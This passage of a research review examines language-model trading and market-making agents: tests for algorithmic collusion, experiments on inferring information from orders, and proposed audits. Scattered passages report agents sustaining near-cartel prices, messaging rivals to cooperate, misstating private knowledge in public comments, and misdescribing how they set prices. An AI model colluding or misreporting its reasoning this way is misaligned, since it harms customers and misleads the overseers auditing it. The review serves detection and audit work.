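Tran and Yu also audited Q-learning traders, which Dou and colleagues had found to punish each other when noise was low. At ordinary noise, the traders went 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, but the rival never reacted to a forced deviation, and the deviation was profitable. When the traders also learned from what other orders would have earned, they traded at about the competitive level, which supports Dou and colleagues' own explanation, over-pruning.

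In the low-noise market, where Dou and colleagues had also found a reaction, the rival did respond in all five sets of runs, significantly in three. But the deviation was still profitable, gaining about 1% of a period's competitive profit, so Tran and Yu call the response weak. Their test forces a deviation for only one period, so it could miss a strategy that punishes only repeated deviations.

This is mildly good news for a market maker, because a customer like GPT-5.5 would send roughly the order flow that break-even pricing in the Kyle model assumes. Simpler models, however, could order far too much or too little for the market they are in. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have audited language models that quote spreads themselves.

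### Different remedies, and a law about agreements

If nobody enforces a high price, a competitor can bring it down by undercutting. The price stays high because no seller tries this, so useful remedies would be new competitors, or training in which agents cut prices and learn that nobody punishes them for it. When a model is only following a bad rule, its owner can fix the problem with a better model or better instructions, and has a financial reason to do so.

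These remedies do not work if rivals match every large price cut. A remedy then has to weaken that response, for example by delaying when sellers see each other's prices. A delay would be awkward for market makers, since customers need to compare current quotes.

Cao and Hu (2026), in *Collusive Pricing Under LLM*, analyse two sellers that use the same model, which is somewhat biased towards recommending high prices and is retrained over time. Competition is the only long-run outcome if the model's answers follow that bias loosely, but high prices can also last if the answers follow it consistently enough. A firm that sets its model to give reproducible answers, as a compliance department might ask, could therefore help to keep prices high. In their theory, this results from the shared model and its settings, so an investigator who looked only for punishment might miss the cause.

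Competition law generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes, so it fits neither kind of high price well. The sellers that matched each other's cuts had made no agreement, and two firms could each buy such a model without ever having been in contact. A firm whose model habitually charges too much has not made an agreement either, and it may be losing money as a result.

Owners may not know that their agents are keeping prices high. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks ChatGPT whether it would lead her to collude with other sellers and is firmly told that it would not. Several such merchants could act in good faith and still end up with prices well above the competitive level.

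Investigators have more evidence to use when the agents communicate. The sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' auctions, for example, wrote each other messages that an investigator could read. Sharing a model might also count as acting together. An earlier version of the study by Fish and colleagues quotes a 2024 brief in which the US Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department argued that competitors act in concert if they jointly hand key decisions to a common algorithm. But two firms that separately choose the same popular model have not obviously acted jointly. Prices also stayed high in Lee's mixed markets, where the models came from different companies.

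It is also unclear whom to hold responsible. In Lee's markets, Gemini did the most to raise the price, but the firms that priced just below it earned more. A rule that penalized the price leader would punish a firm that gained less than its rivals.

Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. They argue that auditors must examine more than the model and its prompt, because what the agent sees and how often it sets a price can determine whether prices end up high or competitive. Tran and Yu's audit requires even more access, because the auditor must be able to copy the running market. If a firm's trading agent cannot be copied, they suggest auditing it in a replica of its market or comparing forced cuts across similar markets, which would give less precise results.

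## Whether language models learn from other traders' orders

A market maker that never colludes still loses money if it cannot infer what other traders know from their orders. The agents in the collusion experiments had little need to do this, because sellers knew their own costs and informed traders knew the asset's exact value. In other experiments, language models traded with each other and had more to gain from working out what the others knew. They were ordinary traders in all of these markets, not designated market makers.

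### When traders can calculate the value

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, adapted a laboratory market known for producing bubbles among human traders. Twenty copies of one model each start with 100 units of cash and 4 shares. Cash earns 5% interest per period, and each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal chance. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so a share is worth 14 throughout.

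Each period, the agents submit orders, and a program picks the single price at which the most shares change hands. The table gives the typical distance between that price and 14, calculated as the square root of the reported mean squared error.

| Traders | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
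| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People (average price in 19 markets) | 20.7 |

The models needed very little inference to behave in the way Henning and colleagues call "textbook-rational". The prompt gives the dividends, the interest rate and the buyback price, and warns that shares bought for more than 14 near the end may fetch only 14. An agent could have taken 14 as the correct value without doing any arithmetic or looking at any trades. People received matching instructions and still paid far more, so the models seem less prone to chase a rising price.

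The agents' price forecasts are limited evidence of how much they learned from the market. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts for the coming period were off by only 0.09 on average, compared with 1.54 for people. But its small errors tended to persist from one period to the next, more than those of most other models. A forecaster that learned from past prices would have corrected them, though there was little incentive to do so because any forecast within 2.5 of the price earned the full reward.

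Four copies of each of the six models then traded in one market. Prices stayed near 14 in two of three runs, and the third produced a smaller bubble than people usually do. Each model's agents finished with an average of between 669 and 690 units of wealth. An agent that never traded could expect to finish with about 674, so there was little to gain from understanding the other traders. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) reports more varied behaviour in the later *Machine Spirits* (2026), where markets ranged from prices at the fundamental value to speculative bubbles, and advanced models exploited weaker ones.

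A market maker in this market could quote 13 and 15 all session and ignore its order flow, because no customer knows anything the market maker does not.

### When traders know only their own values

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post prices, as on a stock exchange. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated a double auction that the economist Vernon Smith ran with people in 1962. Each of the 11 buyers is given the most it can pay for a unit, and each of the 11 sellers is given the least it can accept. These limits run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, so supply equals demand at $2.00, with six trades. The agents aren't told this price and have to find it from each other's offers.

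Each agent can trade once in each of five rounds. A program picks an agent at random up to 300 times per round. The chosen agent can improve on the best offer on its own side, accept the best offer on the other side, or do nothing. The table compares ten runs per model with Smith's traders.

| Traders | Typical distance of prices from $2.00, first round | Same, last round | Trades in last round | Share of possible gains achieved in last round |
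|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $0.24 | $0.07 | 6 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.55 | $0.23 | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.40 | $0.31 | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.49 | $0.56 | 4.1 | 72% |

After five rounds, prices in the best of the language model markets were about as scattered as those of Smith's human traders in the first round. Smith's figures come from a single session, so the exact gap is uncertain, but decades of later experiments also found that human traders converge on the competitive price.

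GPT-5.4 did badly because its agents haggled for too long. They usually improved the best offer by one cent and rarely traded until the bid and the ask had almost met. Closing a gap of $1 this way takes about 100 offers, so a round of 300 turns has room for about three such trades. GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that longer rounds might have produced more trades. Gemini's agents would trade when the gap was still about 50 cents.

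GPT-5.4 mini behaved differently as a buyer and as a seller, although the two sides of the market mirror each other. More than 90% of its sellers' price cuts were a single cent, while nearly 40% of its buyers' increases were more than 25 cents. Average prices were above $2.00 in every round, which favored the sellers. A market maker both buys and sells, so if the model kept these habits in that role, it would often raise its bid in large steps but lower its ask in small ones. This would skew its quotes for no good reason, and it would tend to buy more than it sold.

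The agents also reacted strongly to the first offer, even when it came from the other side of the market. With GPT-5.4, the side that posted second opened at its own limit in all but one case. For example, a buyer able to pay $1.50 would immediately bid $1.50 and give up any chance of a profit. The first offer came from an agent picked at random and gave no information about what the good was worth to anyone else, so this reaction does not show that the agents learned from orders.

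In this market, other traders' orders help an agent predict the price, but they cannot change what the good is worth to it, so the models' failures were mostly in bargaining. Some of these failures would matter less to a market maker, which mainly waits for customers to accept its quotes. But they complicate the evidence on collusion. Agrawal and colleagues treated prices above the competitive level and repeated one-cent cuts as possible signs that sellers were coordinating. Struski and colleagues point out that such signs are hard to interpret if language models don't reach the competitive price even when they are not colluding.

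### When each trader holds part of the information

A market maker's problem is harder because the asset is worth the same to everyone and other traders have information about it. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, built a market of this kind for a different purpose. Ten GPT-5.2 agents trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The true probability is 5% or 95%, and each agent privately sees 200 random draws at that probability. The agents then trade for ten rounds through an order book.

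An agent that relied only on its own draws would misjudge the probability by about 1.2 percentage points on average, while one that saw all ten samples would be off by about 0.4. When the event was four days away, the final price was off by 2.0 points, making it less accurate than a typical agent's own estimate could be. The error also grew as trading went on. Part of the error may be noise, since the final spread averaged 1.3 cents and the last trade could fall on either side of it, but the price clearly did not combine what the ten agents knew.

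Galanis tested inference from trades more directly. A contract paid £1 or nothing depending on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in country A would exceed 1 million. Each fact was equally likely to be true or false. Three agents each knew part of the answer and together knew all of it. They traded in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds. The market maker was Hanson's program, with b set to 100. It sets prices from net sales alone, so the language models were the informed traders.

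Under this pricing rule, an agent that cares only about its current trade does best by moving the price to its own estimate of the probability. The next agent can then infer from the price what the previous one knew. The table below shows the prices that should follow if every agent uses Bayes' rule. Its last column shows where the third agent would move the price if it ignored the earlier trades.

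| Version | The contract pays if | Price after each of the first three trades | Third agent's estimate if it ignores the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are true | 0.75, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| Medium | All three are true | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | 0 |
| Hard | All three are true | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.25 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are true | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

All three facts are true except in the medium version, where the third is false. In the first three versions, each agent knows one fact. In the hard version, for example, the first agent knows that A is true. The other two facts are both true with probability 0.25, so the agent moves the price to 0.25. If A were false, it would have moved the price to 0, so the second agent can tell from the price that A is true.

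In the very hard version, each agent knows the two facts that the puzzle assigns to the others, and the third has to learn from a price that does not move:

1. The first agent knows that B and C are true. The contract then depends on A, so the price should be 0.50. If B and C were both false, the price would have gone to 0, so everybody can rule that out.
2. The second agent knows that A and C are true, and also leaves the price at 0.50. If C were false, it would have known the answer and moved the price to 1 or 0.
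3. The third agent knows that A and B are true. Because the price stayed at 0.50, it can infer that C is true as well, so the contract is worthless.

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, from the small gemma3:4b to Gemini 3 Flash, and 576 more in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table, a final price is right if it was within 0.1 of the contract's true value, and badly wrong if it was more than 0.9 away.

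| Version | Right, January | Right, April | Badly wrong, January | Badly wrong, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69% | 81% | 6% | 0% |
| Medium | 69% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hard | 44% | 51% | 26% | 19% |
| Very hard | 19% | 17% | 30% | 10% |

The medium and hard versions are useful to compare because they have the same payoff rule. The third agent always trades last. In the medium version, it knows a fact that determines the payoff, so the final price can be right even if nobody learns anything from the earlier trades. In the hard version, it has to infer both of the other facts. The April models were right every time in the medium version but only about half the time in the hard version.

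In the very hard version, two thirds of the April markets ended near 0.50, the price an agent would leave if it learned nothing from the others. The stronger models made fewer extreme errors but did not find the answer more often. When Galanis asked the January models separately about the classic logic puzzle behind this version, they described it fairly accurately, but none seems to have recognised it while trading. People also struggle with such puzzles, and most manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. Stronger models have come out since April and may do better.

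More capable teams were more accurate on average in January, mainly because they avoided badly wrong prices. Only Gemini 3 Flash made money on average. Informed traders are a risk to a market maker only if they use their information well. Traders who used Bayes' rule would have taken a total of about £75 per market from Hanson's program, but the three agents together lost about £138 to it, even though it learned nothing from their orders.

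### Advice that did not help

Galanis then ran another 1,728 markets with the January models and told the agents beforehand what the first wave had shown. Galanis gave them their own and the other agents' scores on a capability index, along with the difficulty of their market. Galanis also told them that the third agent usually earned the most, and that public comments, the starting price and the number of rounds made no difference to accuracy.

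The advice did not improve prices. The average error was slightly higher than before, but not significantly so. This is a weak test of whether advice can help, because none of these lessons explains how to infer a fact from a price, and the agents did not see the records of earlier markets, from which they might have worked it out. The advice did make agents more likely to hide or misstate what they knew when they commented publicly.

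### One agent's estimate and Bayes' rule

In one transcript from an easy market, the first agent knew that A was true and correctly put the probability of a payout at 0.75. The price was 0.50, so it should have bought about 110 contracts, which would have moved the price to 0.75 for an expected profit of £13. Instead, it bought 534 and moved the price to 0.995, for an expected loss of about £65. In its notes, the agent described 0.995 as "still below my true belief".

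The other two agents then bought 500 contracts each. If they were following Bayes' rule, the contract was certain to pay, because the second agent would have sold if B were false. The first agent had good reason to doubt that they were, since its own large order might have misled them, but it should still have raised its estimate. If an agent whose fact is false is half as likely to buy as one whose fact is true, two independent purchases raise the probability from 0.75 to 0.89. It should stay at 0.75 only if the purchases give no information about what the buyers know.

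The first agent wrote in its notes that the others might have had good news, but it still put the probability at 0.75. Optiver's models likewise sometimes failed to adjust to new information after an earlier trade. The first agent also failed to act on its own estimate. At 0.75, its contracts were worth £400.50, but it kept them when it could have sold them for almost £534.

The price of 1.00 was still correct, because all three facts were true. But the first agent's oversized order had moved the price nearly to 1.00 before anyone else traded. Some correct prices may therefore result more from reckless trading than from inference. One transcript is not enough to tell how common this is, but because it can happen, a test of inference should record each agent's estimate as well as the market price.

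### From trading to quoting

A language model that fails the hardest of these tasks could still set good quotes, because quoting is easier in one respect. A market maker in the Glosten-Milgrom model only has to judge how much more likely an order is if the asset's value is high than if it is low. It does not have to work out what one customer has inferred about another.

However, a market maker would have to allow for noise traders, which Galanis's markets did not include. When every trader is informed, an agent can do well by treating each purchase as strong evidence of a high value. In the Glosten-Milgrom example with 20% of traders informed, the correct bid after one purchase is only 50. A market maker that treated the purchase as near proof of a high value and bid 90 would lose an average of 40 on the next unit it bought. Galanis's experiments cannot distinguish a model that weighs orders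 correctly from one that overestimates how much every order reveals.

Ignoring orders also costs a market maker more than it costs a trader. A trader that leaves the price at 0.50 because it cannot work out the answer loses nothing, but a market maker has to keep quoting, and it loses money on average when customers trade at quotes it should have updated.

None of these experiments required a language model to continuously quote a bid and an ask and revise both after each order, so they do not show whether a model would keep its spread narrow enough to attract the orders it needs to learn from.

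## How to test a language model as a market maker

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports that most studies rank trading agents by profit over hours or days. Such rankings are weak evidence of how well an agent trades, and weaker evidence of how well it would quote prices as a market maker. In the contests described next, the agents traded for profit and did not have to quote prices.

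### Why profit rankings mislead

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a contest in which ten language models traded currencies, a stock index and precious metals at live prices. Each started with $100,000. After six weeks, Alibaba's Qwen had gained 9.9% and DeepSeek had lost 15.1%.

Luck alone could produce a gap of 25 percentage points. If ten traders have no skill and their six-week returns have a standard deviation of 8 points, the best typically finishes about 25 points ahead of the worst. A trader's returns would have roughly that standard deviation if it held positions worth three times its capital in a currency with a volatility of 8% a year. HKU Business School warns that six weeks of results do not measure long-term ability.

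Rankings can also reflect how much an agent trades. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed recorded prices from four events on Kalshi, a US prediction market. It compared gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, with an agent that traded at random and a simple rule that bets that prices will return to their recent average.

| Agent | Contracts traded | Total profit | Profit per contract |
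|---|---|---|---|
| Random trading | 83 | −$5.13 | −6.2 cents |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 2,077 | −$110.62 | −5.3 cents |
| Simple rule | 714 | $66.68 | 9.3 cents |

The language model lost over 20 times as much as the random trader, but slightly less per contract. The simple rule came first, but it made $64.10 of its $66.68 profit on one Bitcoin event, so its rank is no more reliable than the language model's. The agents could post standing orders, as a market maker does, but the recorded customers could not react to them, so a replay leaves out the informed traders who would spot a bad quote and trade against it.

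The direction of the market also affects the results. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models through three periods of the US stock market, for a total of 91 runs. In 2022, when a fund tracking the S&P 500 lost 18.6%, every model lost less on average. In the 2026 rally, every model earned less than the fund. The models kept about half their money in cash in both periods, which reduces losses when prices fall and gains when they rise. Exposure to the market and to styles such as growth stocks accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. Gains on a market maker's inventory can similarly hide its trading losses. A market maker that loses 2 on each of 1,250 trades breaks even if it happens to hold 500 shares while the price rises by 5.

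Pairs of Wang's runs that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. With that much random variation, the best of ten runs of one agent would typically beat the agent's true average by about 7 points.

Models may also have memorized price moves from the test period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios (return divided by volatility) fell by 51% to 62% when the test period came after the end of the models' training data.

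*The Alpha Illusion*, a May 2026 paper by Ye, Han and colleagues, argues against treating reported trading profits as evidence that an agent is ready for use. The newsletter harbourfrontquant, in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, quotes the paper's conclusion that public evidence is not yet enough to distinguish predictive ability from the effects of leaked information, ignored costs and short samples. *The Alpha Illusion* also argues that the confidence a model expresses in words is not a probability it can trade on. This matters for a market maker, which has to turn a judgment such as "this customer may be informed" into a price.

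Most published work does not rule out these problems. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 18 studies and found none that fully dealt with the timing of information, the model's memory, trading costs or the selection of favourable settings. One study set its agent's attitude to risk to whichever level earned the most during the test.

Wang partly avoids these problems by comparing each decision with a random choice of stock from the same sector on the same day. A simulated market allows a stricter comparison, because the experimenter knows the competitive price.

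### Varying the share of informed traders

This proposed test builds on the Glosten-Milgrom example, and nobody appears to have run it. Two language models act as market makers for an asset worth 0 or 100 with equal chance. A share m of customers is informed. The rest buy or sell at random, but leave if the price is more than 30 from the asset's estimated value. After each trade the experimenter takes over the market maker's position, so inventory plays no role.

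The experimenter changes m between sessions and compares the half-spread with the competitive one, 50m. *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) derives a straight-line relationship from a few general requirements, including that the market maker breaks even on informed trading, so the relationship is not limited to this example. The experimenter has to vary the customers' information rather than a rival market maker's, because uninformed market makers in *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* did not widen their spreads when a rival knew more.

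The table shows the average profit per arriving customer for four ways of quoting, if the market maker serves every customer.

| Half-spread at m = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 | Profit at 0.1 | Profit at 0.2 | Profit at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 20 (competitive) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 10 (ignores m) | 5 | 0 | −10 |
| 7.5, 10, 15 (reacts half as much as it should) | 2.5 | 0 | −5 |
| 10, 15, 25 (constant markup of 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

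A model that ignores information can earn the same average profit as one that quotes competitively. Suppose a test has two sessions at 0.1, one at 0.2 and one at 0.4, all equally long. A market maker that always quotes a half-spread of 10 earns 5 in each session at 0.1, earns 0 at 0.2 and loses 10 at 0.4, for an average of zero. A market maker that quotes the competitive price every time also averages zero.

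The result also depends on the rival. A rival that quotes competitively takes every customer at m = 0.1 by quoting 5, and leaves every customer to the fixed quote at m = 0.4 by quoting 20. The market maker with the fixed quote then loses an average of 2.5 per customer over the same four sessions, although its behaviour has not changed. Plotting its half-spread against m gives the same flat line in both cases. Competitive quotes would give a line with a slope of 50, and a line with that slope that starts above zero indicates a markup.

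Quotes are also much less noisy than profits. An experimenter needs about 400 trades to tell an average profit of 5 from zero, but can read the markup from a single quote. Repeated sessions are needed only because the model's answers vary.

The test needs two versions. In the first, the instructions give m, the share of traders who are informed, so a wrong spread reflects poor calculation or a failure to act on the result. In the second, the model has to infer m from past trades and the asset's true value in each. Customers are on the right side of the trade 55% of the time when m is 0.1 and 70% of the time when it is 0.4. That difference is hard to see in a short history. At a true m of 0.2, an estimate from 30 trades has a standard error of about 0.18, while one from 400 trades has a standard error of about 0.05. A model that sees 30 trades and quotes the wrong spread may have reasoned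 correctly, so its quotes should be compared with those of a program that applies Bayes' rule to the same trades.

The Glosten-Milgrom model is famous, so a language model could pass the first version by reciting a textbook. Reciting fails if the odds change. If the asset is worth 100 with probability 10% and m is 0.2, the correct bid and ask are about 6.9 and 14.3, but a language model that has memorised "10 on either side" would quote 0 and 20.

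### Quotes after a trade

A model can open with a good spread and still revise its quotes badly. Optiver's models sometimes adjusted once and then stopped. The next table gives the correct quotes before and after a customer buys.

| Informed share | Opening bid and ask | Bid and ask after one purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45 and 55 | 50 and 59.9 |
| 0.2 | 40 and 60 | 50 and 69.2 |
| 0.4 | 30 and 70 | 50 and 84.5 |

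The bid should rise to 50 in every case, while the new ask depends on m. A model that has learned only that prices rise after a purchase might move both quotes by the same amount regardless of m.

Inventory management can look like learning from orders. A market maker that has just sold a unit may raise its quotes to buy the unit back. If the experimenter takes over its position, the model no longer has a reason to do this, but it may keep the habit. The experimenter can check by telling the model that a particular order comes from a program that trades at random. That order contains no information, so the model should not change its quotes, and any change comes from habit.

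### Separating collusion from habit

If the two market makers quote more than the competitive half-spread, the easiest check is to run the same model alone, where it cannot collude. A lone market maker's best half-spread is 30, the most that uninformed customers accept, whereas two competitors should quote 10 when m is 0.2.

| Half-spread alone | Half-spread with a rival | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
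| 30 | 10 | It competes when it has a rival |
| 20 | 20 | It follows a fixed rule and ignores the rival |
| 30 | 30 | It colludes, or overlooks the rival |

A forced undercut, as in the audit by Tran and Yu, can help distinguish between the two explanations in the last row, and it also works at less extreme spreads. Suppose both market makers quote 20, and in a copy of the market the experimenter makes one of them quote 18 for a single customer. That market maker gains 3 from the cut if the rival stays at 20, but loses 2 overall if the rival then quotes less than 20 and wins the next customer.

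A response to a price cut is weaker evidence of punishment here than in markets for goods, where a seller that cared only about current profit lowered its price by about 40% of a rival's cut. When the best quote wins every customer, an equally short-sighted market maker would answer a quote of 18 with 17. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the cut after instructing the model to consider only the current customer. If both market makers return to 20 after a brief price war, the war probably serves to protect the wide spread. If quotes keep falling towards 10, the cut has started competition that was missing before.

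Two other things can be mistaken for punishment. A rival may take a narrower quote as a sign that fewer customers are informed, so both market makers should be told m. The copies may also differ by chance, and copies without a forced cut show how much difference to expect. When Tran and Yu made such copies, the models they ran on their own servers gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls, but the models they reached through OpenAI's service did so in only 23% to 45%.

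Changing the units reveals whether a model uses a fixed spread. If the asset is worth 0 or 1,000, the half-spread should rise from 10 to 100, and a model that stays at 10 is reacting to familiar numbers. A percentage rule, like the one in Lopez-Lira's instructions, would pass this test but fail if a constant were added to both values. If the asset is worth 1,000 or 1,100, the correct half-spread is still 10, but a market maker that quotes 20% either side of its estimate would have a half-spread of 210.

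Finally, the experimenter can compare markets where both market makers use the same model with markets where they use different models. The spread can be narrower in the mixed markets even if copies of a model don't collude. Suppose one model always quotes a half-spread of 20 and another always quotes 12. The best half-spread averages 16 across the two same-model markets but is 12 in the mixed market. The experimenter can test each model against a scripted rival to see how much of the difference comes from the models' usual quotes.

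### Quoting under stress

A stress test has to let the model widen its spread or stop quoting, which most simulations so far have not done. It also has to distinguish justified withdrawals from needless ones. If m jumps from 0.2 to 0.5, the competitive half-spread becomes 25. Uninformed customers still accept that, so a market maker should keep quoting. If m jumps to 0.7, the competitive half-spread would be 35, the uninformed customers leave, and every quote that attracts an order loses money. A model that stops quoting in both cases withdraws too readily, while one that keeps quoting in both may look reliable but is only following its instructions and losing money in the second case.

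False news is another way to stress-test a market maker. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three language models a position in one stock and showed them a fake headline. All three sold everything. When 400 simulated agents made the same decision, the market crashed in every run. These agents were investors, but the same headline could make several market makers withdraw their bids together. The experimenter can show it to five copies of a model and count how often all five withdraw, then repeat the test with five different models.

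Wang and Saxena also found that automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the model prevented the crashes. But a halt removes a market maker's quotes. The test record should therefore show whether the model or an outside control withdrew them, because a cautious control can make a steady model look fragile or hide a reckless model's risk-taking.

### Wording and stated reasons

One sentence in the instructions can change an agent's behaviour a great deal. In Wang's experiments, a rule asking for 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets cut the share of money that GPT-5.6 Luna held in stocks by 30 percentage points. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model's prices shifted when a rival changed the presentation of market data but not the numbers. A test of market makers should therefore use several sets of instructions, such as one that only states the goal of profit,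 one that stresses the duty to provide liquidity, and one that warns of informed customers. If the slope against m is close to 50 with one wording and zero with another, the result depends on the wording as much as on the model.

The experimenter must choose the prompt wordings before seeing any results and report all of them. Otherwise she can keep trying wordings until one gives the result she wants. Xu and colleagues point out that running the chosen wording many times does not correct for having picked the best one.

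A model's behaviour needs to be tested directly, because its reasoning can be described accurately even when its prices are uncompetitive. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared reasoning and behaviour for nine models that sold goods. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately but misdescribed how it arrived at its prices. The model that described its pricing most accurately still charged more than the competitive price, so a reader who checked only for honest explanations would have missed the overpricing.

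Agents can also talk about cooperation without practising it. Tran and Yu let informed traders running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, send each other messages. The traders proposed acting together in about 80% of the messages, but they never made a threat and did not respond when a rival deviated. A written plan can also do little to determine an agent's behaviour. GPT-5.2, acting as a seller of goods, wrote itself a plan to match price cuts and matched them in full. When the researchers restored the same plan and prices but told it to consider only the current period, it matched just 40% of a cut, about what a seller with no interest in punishment would do.

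The model's stated estimate of m is still useful for locating a mistake. Suppose m is 0.4 and the model quotes a half-spread of 10 when it should quote 20. If it estimates m at 0.2, the quote is consistent with the estimate, and the mistake is in the estimate. If it estimates m correctly at 0.4, the mistake is in how it set the quote. The tester should ask a copy of the model for the estimate, because asking the original about informed customers might improve its quotes.

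### Records of real market makers

Outside a simulation, nobody knows m, and a regulator usually cannot copy the market and force a cut, so she has to work from records. Ren and colleagues say that to reconstruct one decision by a trading agent, a reviewer needs five things: the inputs and when they arrived, the agent's reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. No study they reviewed recorded more than three of these.

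Testing a market maker requires a fuller record than testing an ordinary trader, because a market maker's most important decision on a bad day may be to cancel a quote, and a list of trades doesn't include cancellations. The record needs to include every quote and cancellation, the rivals' quotes the market maker could see at the time, its inventory, and its estimate of the asset's value if it made one.

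Rerunning a decision is only a partial substitute. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues cite, leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs 50% to 96% of the time. Small models almost always repeated their decisions but were only 20% to 42% accurate. A rerun may give a different quote by chance or because the supplier updated the model, and only a record of the model version can rule out an update.

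US brokers must keep electronic records in a form that shows later changes, but according to Ren and colleagues, the rules do not settle whether an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning count as records. The model risk guidance that US bank regulators issued in April 2026 does not cover AI agents. European guidance holds a firm fully responsible for algorithms it buys, though the firm may not be able to tell when the supplier changes them.

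Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded how agents at different firms coordinate in a live market, and this is the largest gap in the research. The best large record so far, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, covers 3,505 agents from a single operator that traded their users' money for 21 days. All of them ran the same model, and none were market makers.

Suppose three market makers double their spreads on the same morning. They may have reacted to the same news, copied each other's quotes, or received the same model update overnight. Each firm's own records could look reasonable. To tell these causes apart, a regulator would need all three firms' quotes, timestamped on a common clock, and the news each model received and the version each firm was running.
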